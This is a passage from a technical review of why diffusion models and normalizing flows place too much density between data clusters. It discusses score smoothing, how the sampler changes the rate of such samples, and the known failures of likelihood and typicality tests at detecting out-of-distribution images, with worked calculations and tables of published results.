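> s_τ(x) = ∇ log p_τ(x)

Here p_τ is the density of the data after adding noise of size τ. Networks usually predict the noise divided by τ, for which the best prediction is −τ s_τ(x). The best prediction of the clean data point is

> x̂₀ = x + τ² s_τ(x)

This is the average of the clean points that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. Many models also shrink the data as they add noise, which changes the formulas slightly but not the argument.

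### Samples between neighbouring clusters

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three equally large one-dimensional clusters, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. None of the training points lay in the gaps between clusters. When they drew 100 million samples from the trained model, some fell in the gaps, and these were rarer farther from the nearest centre. The same number of draws from the true distribution would contain, on average, about 0.2 points lying more than six standard deviations from their own centre.

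More training data, more sampling steps and greater distance between clusters all reduced the number of in-between samples. When the third cluster moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. A single fitted Gaussian does the opposite, putting a larger share of its probability in the gap as the clusters move apart.

In two dimensions, Aithal and colleagues used training data of 100,000 points from 25 clusters in a square grid. Samples appeared between nearest neighbours but not between diagonal neighbours. They then rotated the grid by 45 degrees, which placed diagonal neighbours side by side along the horizontal axis. Samples still did not appear between them, so the effect depends on the distance between clusters, not the direction of the axes.

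Each cluster here keeps its own peak, unlike in a mixture with merged components. The density is lowest near the midpoint between clusters, but it is still too high there.

### The step in the score

Between two clusters, the score has to change sign abruptly. If x is the position relative to the midpoint, a is half the distance between the centres and σ is the standard deviation of each cluster, the true score without added noise is

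> s(x) = [a tanh(ax/σ²) − x] / σ²

For two of these clusters, a = 0.5 and σ = 0.05. The score is −189 at 0.01 to the left of the midpoint and +189 at 0.01 to the right. Its slope at the midpoint is (a²/σ² − 1)/σ² = 39,600.

Adding up the score along the line from the midpoint to a cluster centre gives the difference in log-density between them:

> log p(centre) − log p(midpoint) = ∫ s(x) dx = a²/(2σ²) − log 2 ≈ 49 nats

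The difference grows with the square of the distance between clusters. It is therefore 199 nats between the clusters at 2 and 4, and about twice as large for diagonal neighbours in the grid as for nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues compared the true score with the one the network had learned. At low noise levels, the network had replaced the true score's step with a gentler slope. When they ran the sampler with the true score, it produced no samples between the clusters. This is the best evidence that the error in the learned score causes the problem, because only the score changed.

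A simple model shows how much a gentler slope matters. Replace the step with a straight line of slope L through the midpoint, and keep the true score from the point where this line meets it. The difference in log-density is then

> [a²/(2σ²)] × Lσ²/(1 + Lσ²)

The last column of the table shows how often a typicality test flags a single point from the middle of the gap. It assumes that the data have 99 more axes with ordinary cluster noise and that the model fits all of them correctly.

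| Slope of the score at the midpoint | Midpoint below cluster centre (nats) | Single in-between points flagged at d = 100, 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 39,600 (true score) | 49 | 100% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 100% |
| 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 10 | 26% |

At a slope of 100, only about 0.01% of the model's probability lies in each gap, the region between two centres that is at least six standard deviations from both. A model can therefore generate very few samples in the gaps and still assign them a density that passes the test in high dimensions.

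The calculation treats the learned score at zero noise as the gradient of the model's log-density. But the sampler uses the score at every noise level, so the density it samples from also depends on score errors at the other levels.

The measured rate of samples between modes gives a rough check on how much density a model places there. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) used clusters at 1, 1.5 and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.035. About 0.005% of the model's samples were more than six standard deviations from every centre. If all of these fell in the two gaps, the model's average density there was about 9 nats below its peaks, while the true density was about 20 nats below. In one dimension, a likelihood test would still flag such points easily. If the same error occurred on one axis of a 100-dimensional problem,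 a drop of 9 nats would fall within the typical band of ±13.9 nats, while a drop of 20 would fall outside it.

In a grid of 25 clusters, the rate was 1.2%. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) report 20% for a similar grid in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, but they count every sample more than three standard deviations from the nearest centre. The rate evidently depends a lot on the network, the spacing between clusters and which samples are counted.

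Bhosale and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the model's density at a distance δ from the data:

> q(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here C is the lowest density at the edge of the data region, S is the largest size of the score, and L is the score's largest slope. The bound guarantees that some density remains in the gap, but it can be very loose. With the true score of the clusters at 1 and 2, it allows the log density to fall by about 831 nats between the six-standard-deviation edge and the midpoint, while the actual fall is 31 nats.

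### Why training leaves the score too smooth

The loss averages over noisy data points, and at low noise levels almost none of them lie in the middle of the gap. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) works out the consequences for a data set of just two training points, at −1 and +1.

As the noise level approaches zero, the exact score for these points also becomes a step. Chen trained small networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that they learned a nearly straight line between the points. The line joins the exact score at a distance of κτ inside each point, and a stronger penalty gives a smaller κ. Chen proves that functions of this shape keep the loss small and that their smoothness is within a constant factor of that of the smoothest function that does so.

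With this score, the path of a sample has an exact solution. Suppose denoising starts from the two points blurred by a small amount of noise. A sample ends between the two points if it starts more than κ standard deviations inside the nearer one. Otherwise it ends exactly on a training point. The share of in-between samples is therefore the Gaussian tail probability Φ(−κ). For small τ, the extra loss works out at

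> (1 + κ²) Φ(−κ) − κ φ(κ)

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. With κ = 2, 2.3% of samples end between the points and the loss rises by only 0.006. With κ = 3, the figures are 0.13% and 0.0002. For scale, a network that always predicted zero noise would have a loss of 1. Most of these samples end close to one of the two points, but the density is positive everywhere between them.

Chen considers this smoothing useful. A model with the exact score of a finite training set would only reproduce its training points, so generating new samples requires an imperfect score. Engineers want the model to fill the space between training points within a cluster, but the loss has no term that distinguishes this space from the gaps between clusters.

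Bhosale and colleagues found that stronger weight regularization and a smaller training set each made the learned score smoother and produced more samples in the gaps between their one-dimensional clusters, as this account predicts.

### How the sampler changes the rate

The sampling method also affects how many samples fall between clusters. The standard sampler, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at every step, whereas a popular faster one, DDIM, is deterministic. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran both with the same trained network on a grid of 25 clusters. DDIM produced many more samples between clusters, even when it took smaller steps.

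They explain this with a proof that uses the exact score. Late in sampling, a deterministic path very close to the midpoint moves away too slowly to reach either cluster in the remaining time, though noise can push a path out of this region. They conclude that samples can fall between modes even when the score is not smoothed.

This does not show that an exact score would produce too many such samples. With an exact score and no numerical error, both samplers have the same distribution at every noise level, as Ashiq and colleagues note. Paths then get stuck in the gap only as often as the true distribution puts points there, which is almost never. It is more plausible that errors in the score bring too many paths close to the midpoint and DDPM's noise moves some of them away. Consistent with this, adding a few noisy steps at the end of DDIM sampling lowered the rate.

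Several proposed remedies also change only the sampling. For example, *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) steepens the score between modes, and *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) steers samples as they form. These methods may give cleaner samples, but they don't improve an anomaly test that uses the original network. Bhosale and colleagues instead add a penalty on smooth scores to the training loss. This roughly halved the rate on their one-dimensional clusters, from 0.0052% to 0.0027%, but lowered it only from 1.18% to 1.08% on the grid.

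### Shapes and hands

Aithal and colleagues also looked for the effect in images. They trained a model on 5,000 small black-and-white pictures, each divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability one half and never more than once. About 5% of the images the model generated contained the same shape twice.

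Aithal and colleagues argue that images with two squares come from interpolation in the network's internal representation, although such an image is not a blend of two training images. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map in which images with two squares lie between two groups of images with one square. This evidence is weak because the map was made with t-SNE, which does not preserve distances reliably. In pixel space, the two-square images look more like the earlier points that mixed coordinates from two clusters.

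For the hands, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of human hands against a white background. Some generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight fingers. The comparison with the Gaussian clusters is an analogy, because nobody has shown that hands with different finger positions form separate clusters or that a six-fingered hand lies between two of them.

### Whether in-between points pass the tests

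Aithal and colleagues counted generated samples but did not run a likelihood or typicality test, although a diffusion model allows both. A weighted sum of the model's denoising errors gives a lower bound on log q(x). The deterministic sampler, run without numerical error, is an invertible map, so the change-of-variables formula gives the density of its samples, as for a flow.

Published tests of diffusion likelihoods mostly compare whole image data sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The likelihood bound was higher for pictures of house numbers (SVHN) than for CIFAR-10, so a test that flags images with low likelihood fails to detect the house numbers.

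*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) applies the typicality test to diffusion models. The table gives the AUROC for a model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Anomalies | Single images | Batches of five |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
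| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet32) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The test works well on house numbers, but it rates faces as more typical than data like the model's training data, and testing images in batches does not help. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports better results with a different diffusion model and single images, but the anomalies were house numbers and artificial images such as constant colours. None of these experiments isolates points between clusters, so we cannot tell whether smoothing caused the low scores.

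Some newer tests use the score directly. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the ratio

> T(x) = |s(x)|² / κ(x)

where κ(x) is minus the sum of the score's slopes along all axes. For a high-dimensional Gaussian, T is usually close to 1. In the 100-dimensional example, normal points scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. With the true score, points in the gap would have a T of about 1.35 or more on average. But if the network has smoothed the slope to 100, their average T is within about 0.01 of normal. The test then fails for the same reason as the likelihood test, because both depend on the step that the network did not learn.

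Other detectors add noise to an input, remove it with the network and measure the error. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) show that this error can be lower for anomalies than for normal data. They split the average difference in error between anomalies and normal data into two terms. The first measures the mismatch between their scores and is never negative. The second depends on how hard each kind of input is to denoise. If the anomalies are easy enough to denoise, the second term is negative and outweighs the first. DUO therefore also measures how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. This raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier method, again on pairs of image data sets.

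### The variance of the predicted image

Aithal and colleagues built a detector for samples that fall between clusters. During sampling, the network predicts the finished image x̂₀ at every step. This prediction settles well before the end if the sample ends in a cluster, but keeps changing if it ends in a gap, because small movements of the sample shift the prediction from one cluster towards the other. The detector computes the variance of x̂₀ over a chosen range of steps and rejects samples for which it is high.

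| Data | In-between or invalid samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters in one dimension | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The results on synthetic data are good, but the range of steps has to suit the data. The range covered the last 15 steps for the one-dimensional clusters and a much earlier part of sampling for the shapes. The result for hands comes from only about 130 labelled images. Sobieski and colleagues independently tested the detector on 128 generated hands and also found it effective, after choosing the best range of steps for those images.

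When in-between samples are rare, most of the samples the filter discards are valid. At the 0.005% rate that Bhosale and colleagues measured, a filter that keeps 98% of valid samples would discard about 400 valid samples for every in-between sample it removed.

An anomaly detector has to judge inputs that the model did not generate, and these have no sampling path. Aithal and colleagues describe a variant that could handle them. It adds noise to a finished image at several levels, predicts the clean image each time and computes the variance of the predictions. They used it only to filter the handwritten digits a model had generated before training the next model on them. Filtering improved the later models compared with discarding images at random, but this does not show how well the variant detects anomalies among images the model did not generate.

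In principle, it could do better than a density test. In the 100-dimensional example, if the added noise is as large as the clusters' own standard deviation and the score is exact, the total variance of the predictions is about twice as large for a point midway between two clusters as for a normal point. The variance differs little among normal points, because it depends on the added noise and not on where in the cluster the point lies. However, if the network has smoothed the slope to 100 at this noise level too, the variance is only about 5% higher for the midway point, which is about as much as it varies by chance with ten noise draws.

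Sobieski and colleagues got better results on hands by estimating local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the model could vary an image. They estimate it from the model's error in predicting small amounts of added noise, averaged over 32 draws, so the method needs only the finished image and could also score images the model didn't generate. But they tested it on generated images, and they suggest that when the data is varied, a valid but complicated image can score as high as a malformed hand. An anomaly that is easy to denoise could score too low, as Javid and colleagues found with reconstruction error.

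## Image data: how much of the failure this mechanism explains

In the best-known failures of density models, a model gives higher likelihoods to images from another data set than to images from the one it was trained on. This happens with the house numbers of SVHN when the model is trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and with MNIST digits when it is trained on the clothing of Fashion-MNIST. The evidence suggests that excess density in the gaps between clusters explains a small part of the Fashion-MNIST failure and very little of the CIFAR-10 failure. It would contribute if each kind of object or garment formed its own cluster and the house numbers or digits lay in the gaps.

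Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow built from convolutions, on CIFAR-10. They then flagged images with low likelihood to detect SVHN's house numbers. The AUROC was 0.09, meaning that in about nine of ten random pairs of one image from each dataset, the house number had the higher likelihood. PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, reached 0.13. When Glow was trained on SVHN instead, the same test detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.98.

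### How the typicality test did on these pairs

Nalisnick and colleagues ran their typicality test on Glow, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that draws a short vector of hidden values from a Gaussian and turns it into an image with a neural network. The table gives the percentage of batches the test flagged. The test flagged at most 5% of normal batches.

| Model and training data | Anomalies | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
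|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, clothing | Letters (NotMNIST) | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Digits | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VAE, clothing | Digits | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| VAE, clothing | Letters | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
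| Glow, ImageNet | House numbers | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

When given 10 images at a time, the typicality test detects the anomalies in both well-known dataset pairs almost every time. The test is less reliable on single images. If the log-densities of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images are normally distributed with the same spread, the 42% detection rate for two images at a time implies that the average log-density of house numbers is about 1.7 standard deviations above that of CIFAR-10 images. Under the same assumption, the AUROC of 0.09 from Schirrmeister and colleagues' separately trained Glow implies a gap of 1.9. With a gap of 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations, the test would flag only about a fifth to a quarter of single house numbers.

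This excess density alone does not rule out the in-between explanation. In the earlier example of a diagonal Gaussian fitted to clusters that differ on 100 axes, the density at the noisy midpoint was also 1.9 standard deviations too high. But the bridge a flow leaves between clusters is usually less dense than the clusters.

Another of the paper's tests uses only the base point z and flags a batch if the distances from the centre are unusual. With Glow, it flagged none of the batches of digits, even with 25 images in each, so the digits' base points lie at roughly the usual distance. Their high likelihood must therefore come mainly from the Jacobian term, so Glow stretches space less around digits than around clothing. A bridge would instead require the map to stretch space more than it does within the clusters.

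The typicality test fails completely on letters with PixelCNN, because the letters' log-densities have almost the same distribution as those of clothing. A Glow model trained on CelebA faces has the same problem with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Their average log-density was even closer to the entropy estimate than that of held-out faces, so larger batches would not help. A filled gap would produce this pattern, but so would any other error that happened to give the two sets equal densities.

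When a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 was given CIFAR-100 images, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. Nalisnick and colleagues find this unsurprising because they regard CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100. But their theorem makes an exception only when the anomalies' typical set lies inside the model's, and their explanation puts the training data inside the anomalies instead. The result would fit the theorem if the model had spread its density widely enough to cover CIFAR-100 as well.

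A test that uses more than the log-density can still detect some of these anomalies. The paper also reports results for maximum mean discrepancy, which here compares the gradients of the model's log-density at test and training images. With PixelCNN, this test flagged 36% of pairs of letters and every batch of 10. On digits it did worse than the typicality test, flagging 27% of batches of 10.

### One Gaussian for each class

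Kamoi and Kobayashi, whose two-dimensional flows left density between clusters, tested the same explanation on images. They trained a VAE and a Glow on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, trousers and sneakers, which look different enough to form separate clusters. One version of each model had the usual single Gaussian as its base distribution, which for a VAE is the distribution of the hidden values. The other had two Gaussians, one for trousers and one for sneakers. As a control, they trained single-Gaussian models on one class at a time. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, where higher values make the digits easier to detect.

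| Base and training data | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, both classes | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| One Gaussian, trousers only | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| One Gaussian, sneakers only | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Two Gaussians, both classes | 2,822 | 2,680 |

The two-Gaussian base raises the figure by 1,174 nats for the VAE and 1,308 for Glow. But a model trained only on sneakers has no gap between classes to fill, and it still assigns digits a far higher likelihood than the two-Gaussian model does.

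The control also limits how much a bridge between the classes can explain. If we combined the two single-class models into an equal-weight mixture, as Bevins and colleagues combined their flows, the mixture would have no bridge between the classes. Its density at every image would be at least half that of either model, so its average negative log-likelihood for digits would be at most log 2 above the lower of the two single-class values. The resulting upper bounds are 1,596 for Glow and 1,579 for the VAE.

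For Glow, removing the bridge therefore gains at most 224 of the 1,308 nats, or 17%. For the VAE it gains nothing, because 1,579 is lower than the jointly trained model's 1,648. These are averages from single training runs, so the percentages are rough. Each class may also contain smaller clusters, such as low-top and high-top sneakers, and the control does not remove any gaps between them.

Most of the gain probably comes from the new base. For Glow, Kamoi and Kobayashi placed the two Gaussians at +50 and −50 on the first coordinate. Training then makes that coordinate act like a classifier that outputs +50 for one class and −50 for the other. A digit resembles neither class, and if its first coordinate lands near zero, it loses 50²/2 = 1,250 nats, close to the observed 1,308.

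The size of the effect thus depends on a distance that the engineer chose. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried components whose log-density falls with the fourth power of distance, and with these a distance of only about 10 produces the same loss of 1,250 nats. The digits do fall between the two classes in this model, but along a coordinate on which training with labels had separated the classes. Such a model may be a useful detector, but its results don't show how much density the ordinary model had put in the gap.

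The method worked less well on more varied data. With four classes of clothing, the digits' likelihood fell, but the reversal did not disappear completely. Even a single CIFAR-10 class was too diverse, so Kamoi and Kobayashi divided each of two classes into four parts with k-means and trained on one part of each. The two-Gaussian base lowered the likelihood of SVHN's house numbers under the VAE but had only a limited effect on Glow. Glow's Gaussians were at ±200, so an image with a base point halfway between them would have had a log-likelihood 20,000 nats lower. The house numbers' base points were near those of the training images, which is evidence against the idea that house numbers lie between these clusters.

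### Dense regions outside the typical set

If filled gaps explain so little, something else must give digits and house numbers their high likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues propose that these images lie in a region of high density but outside the typical set, like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. This could happen even with a perfect model.

Wang and colleagues tested how complicated a model has to be to show the reversal. Their simplest model was a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted to CIFAR-10. They scored single SVHN images with a likelihood test, a two-sided version that also flags images of unusually high likelihood, and their own white-noise test, which predicts each pixel value from earlier ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The entries are AUROC values.

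| Model of CIFAR-10 | Likelihood test | Two-sided test | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| VAE, 64 hidden values | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| VAE, 512 hidden values | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The Gaussian shows the strongest reversal of all, but this reversal does not require clusters. The fitted Gaussian depends only on the mean and covariance of the training images, so a data set with the same mean and covariance but no clusters would give the same model and the same 0.02. The Gaussian would merge any clusters that CIFAR-10 has, but its reversal does not by itself support the in-between explanation.

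A single Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, however, so this result does not show that the *true* density of CIFAR-10 is higher at house numbers. Wang and colleagues came closer to that question by using a VAE as the true distribution and training a PixelCNN++ on 80,000 images drawn from it. They made anomalies by setting half of the VAE's hidden values to zero, which moves them towards the dense centre. These anomalies had higher density under the true distribution, and the PixelCNN++ also ranked them higher. A reversal can therefore occur without any error in the model, at least for anomalies made this way.

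This explanation is compatible with filled gaps, because both effects can act on the same point. Kamoi and Kobayashi's ten-dimensional version of their toy experiment mixes the two effects. Their anomalies came from the middle of the gap and had a variance of 0.01 on every axis, while the normal data had a variance of 1 on the nine axes along which the clusters did not differ. Under an accurate model, those nine axes alone make the anomalies about 4.5 nats denser than normal data. An experiment that measures the effect of the gap should use anomalies that vary like normal data on those nine axes. If these anomalies still pass a two-sided test, a dense centre cannot be the reason.

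### Errors in the learned density

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. They find it implausible that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would produce a house number, even in infinitely many draws. If it never would, its density on house numbers is zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. They acknowledge that nobody can test this premise.

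They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Their example resembles the biased coin, where the typical set excludes the most probable sequence. If we replace one of the typical sequences with that one, the set stays the same size and its total probability rises. The definition of an anomaly gives no reason to prefer the original set.

Their explanation of why models still generate good images resembles the calculation of wasted probability for the two-cluster Gaussian. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and the model assigns 1% of its probability to 10,000 images that never occur and spreads the rest evenly over the real ones. Each of the 10,000 images is then slightly more probable than any real one, but the average log-likelihood falls by only 0.01 nats. If there are only 100 such images, 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each of them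 as likely as before, and the loss is 0.0001 nats. Smooth images plausibly occupy a much smaller volume than textured ones, so a tiny share of misplaced probability could be enough to give them very high density.

In a supplementary experiment, a PixelCNN++ was trained to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower the likelihood of digits. The AUROC for digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The paper notes that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had already shown in 2020 that flows can learn the same separation. These results show that the networks can represent a density that is low on digits, but that maximum likelihood does not find one. They don't establish that the true density there is zero, because the new objective would have lowered the likelihood of digits in either case.

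A filled gap is one kind of estimation error, so this explanation includes the in-between mechanism. It is broader because the errors could occur anywhere. One could distinguish the two by training a model on samples from a known distribution with separate clusters, then comparing its error at two sets of points equally far from the nearest cluster, one set between clusters and one outside all of them. The in-between mechanism predicts larger errors between the clusters. The volume argument predicts that the errors depend on how smooth the images are.

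The paper also proves that no score computed from the density can detect every anomaly. For any such score, some other distribution produces samples that get the same scores as normal data. The points that mixed coordinates from two clusters are an example, because the merged Gaussian gave them exactly the same distribution of log-densities as normal points.

### Features that all images share

Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that most of an image's likelihood reflects local smoothness, which has little to do with what the image shows. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection. For every pair of models, the likelihoods they assigned to the same images had a rank correlation above 0.96.

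A Glow trained on house numbers (SVHN) ranks images in nearly the same order as one trained on CIFAR-10. If house numbers scored highly because they lay between the clusters of CIFAR-10, their rank should depend on what those clusters are. This result is the strongest evidence against filled gaps as the main cause of the failure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Further experiments show what the models respond to:

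- A crude score based only on the difference between each pixel and the average of its neighbourhood had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods.
- Small Glows trained on patches of 8 by 8 pixels reached more than 0.95.
- When the researchers combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, the result looked like the second image, but its likelihood followed the first. The correlations were above 0.8 for the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 for the other.

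Convolutions cause part of the failure. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing them with fully connected layers raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.15 to 0.81. It also made the model fit normal images much worse, at 4.8 bits per pixel instead of 2.9, a loss of about 1,030 nats per image. Both networks were trained on the same classes of clothing, with the same gaps between them, so the gaps alone are hard to accept as the explanation for such a large change in AUROC.

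Removing the shared part of the likelihood also helps. Schirrmeister and colleagues did this either by subtracting the log-likelihood under a Glow trained on the Tiny Images collection or by using only the last of Glow's three scales, which holds the most global features. All models in the table were trained on CIFAR-10, and the entries are again AUROC values.

| Anomalies | Full likelihood | Difference from general model | Last scale only |
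|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If the CIFAR-10 model had filled in the region of the house numbers as if it held normal data, subtracting the general model should not have revealed them so clearly. The model evidently learned to distinguish house numbers from its training data, but the shared features outweighed this difference in the full likelihood.

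CIFAR-100 is the harder case, as its images have much the same texture as CIFAR-10 but show different objects. Both corrections leave the AUROC below 0.7. Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++, the likelihood, two-sided and white-noise tests had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58. The white-noise test on the errors of a VAE reached 0.84, while the VAE's likelihood reached 0.51, so the errors contain information about the new objects that the likelihood does not reveal.

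Filled gaps could matter more for CIFAR-100 than for house numbers, since a new kind of animal may well resemble two known kinds. One could test this directly by training a separate Glow on each CIFAR-10 class and combining them into a mixture, as in the calculation for trousers and sneakers. If the mixture detected CIFAR-100 much better than a single Glow trained on all ten classes, filled gaps between the classes would be part of the problem.

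The shared features also make any filled gap harder to detect. In the two-cluster example, ordinary noise on 3,071 other axes hid a deviation of 16.8 nats on one axis. In photographs, differences in smoothness can hide a deviation in the same way, and they affect the log-density much more than that noise did. A correlation of 0.96 is therefore compatible with many filled gaps, because they would hardly change the ranking of whole images. They could still determine whether a test detects an unfamiliar object.

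### Coordinates and dimension

*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* makes a more basic objection to the likelihood test. Where the density is positive, a smooth change of coordinates can put points in any order of density, so even a perfect model would not justify calling low-density points anomalous. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that no such change can move density onto points outside the support of the true distribution. Their reply answers the objection only if anomalies lie outside the support, a premise they call untestable.

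If a model places 5% of its probability between two clusters, it still places 5% there after any invertible change of coordinates, but the density there can change. Coordinates that stretch the gap by a factor of 1,000 lower its log-density by 6.9 nats, which could be enough for a low-dimensional likelihood test to flag points in the gap. Scoring the same images under the same model before and after such a change could separate the effect of the coordinates from that of the filled gap, because the change would alter the images' ranking but not the probability in the gap.

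The difference between two models' log-densities does not depend on the coordinates, because the Jacobian term cancels. Schirrmeister and colleagues' subtraction therefore removes the coordinate effect along with the shared features, and we cannot tell from its success on SVHN which of the two mattered more.

Images that almost never occur can also have high density because images have many dimensions. Suppose a model, or the true distribution, gives a small share m of its probability to very smooth images, which vary half as much as ordinary images in 1,000 directions and just as much in the rest. The smaller variation raises their log-density by 1,000 log 2 ≈ 693 nats. They are therefore as dense as ordinary images even if m is only e⁻⁶⁹³, which is so small that nobody would ever see the model generate one.

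This extends the argument about small volumes to continuous data, and it applies with or without estimation error. It is an alternative to the in-between mechanism as an explanation for the SVHN failure, because smooth images need not lie between clusters. Local intrinsic dimension, which Sobieski and colleagues estimated for generated hands, could help distinguish the two explanations. Points in a gap should vary in about as many directions as normal images, while images that have high density because they are smooth should vary in fewer.

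Low dimension is also the starting point of Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. They assume that real images lie near a low-dimensional surface and that a flow becomes very steep away from it. To detect steepness cheaply, they map an image to its base point and back again. In exact arithmetic the image would return unchanged, but on a computer

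> |x − x′| ≤ L |δ_z| + |δ_x|

where x′ is the returned image, L is the local steepness of the map from base to data, and δ_z and δ_x are rounding errors. A steep region can therefore produce a visible difference. They increase the difference further by shifting base points that lie at an unusual distance from the centre. On large ImageNet photographs, the method reached an average AUROC above 0.95 over several kinds of anomaly.

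This test might also detect points in the gap of the two-cluster example, where the exact map amplified rounding errors to about 4 units. But with a slope of 100, the error is only about 0.000006, so points in the gap would be harder to detect with a flow that is less steep there.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) still finds the reversal in Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, with SVHN as the anomalies, and reports that it is strongest when the training images are more complex than the anomalies. This agrees with the explanations based on smoothness.

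Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, conclude that likelihood itself is a sound score and that the problem is computing it in pixel space. They used a diffusion model to compute likelihoods on the outputs of pretrained image encoders, and this performed about as well as the best other methods. An encoder both changes the coordinates and discards many low-level details, so the result supports both of those explanations without distinguishing between them. The encoder may also move the clusters. The in-between mechanism could still operate among the encoder's outputs, where pixel noise would no longer hide it.

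*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* still applies the flow to pixels but perturbs each input before scoring it. The perturbation is stronger for inputs that are less similar to a stored set of normal images, and this restores the expected order of likelihoods. The order remains correct even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image. In that case, the information about the image must come from the comparison with the stored set, so the method's success is little evidence of what the flow has learned.

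*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses probabilistic circuits, which build a density from many sums and products of simple distributions. Its test compares batches by the likelihoods at all the nodes of the circuit, not just the final value. Two inputs with the same total density can still differ at other nodes, and a test needs such differences to recognize a point in a filled gap.

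Tabular data offer a useful comparison because their columns have no counterpart to the smoothness of neighbouring pixels. As its title indicates, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare in tabular data. That fits the view that the reversal comes mostly from properties of images. Models could still be filling gaps in tabular data without producing a reversal, because a filled gap usually gives anomalies an ordinary likelihood.

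## Factory inspection with one model for many products

In factory inspection, researchers know where the clusters are, because the photographs of each type of product form their own cluster. In most other image data, they can only guess. An inspection system learns from pictures of undamaged products and has to flag damaged ones. Engineers still almost always train a separate model for each product, according to *MATCH* (2026), but interest in a single model for all products is growing because it costs less to train and run.

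In *Hierarchical Gaussian Mixture Normalizing Flow Modeling for Unified Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that flows with one Gaussian base miss many more defects when they learn all products together, and that a mixture base recovers most of the lost performance. One would expect this if the flows left density between products. But nobody in this line of work has shown that the missed defects lie there, and some of the results point to other causes.

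### From photograph to anomaly score

Flows detect defects poorly when they learn from raw pixels, as *Multi-Flow* (2025) notes, so engineers fit them to the output of another network:

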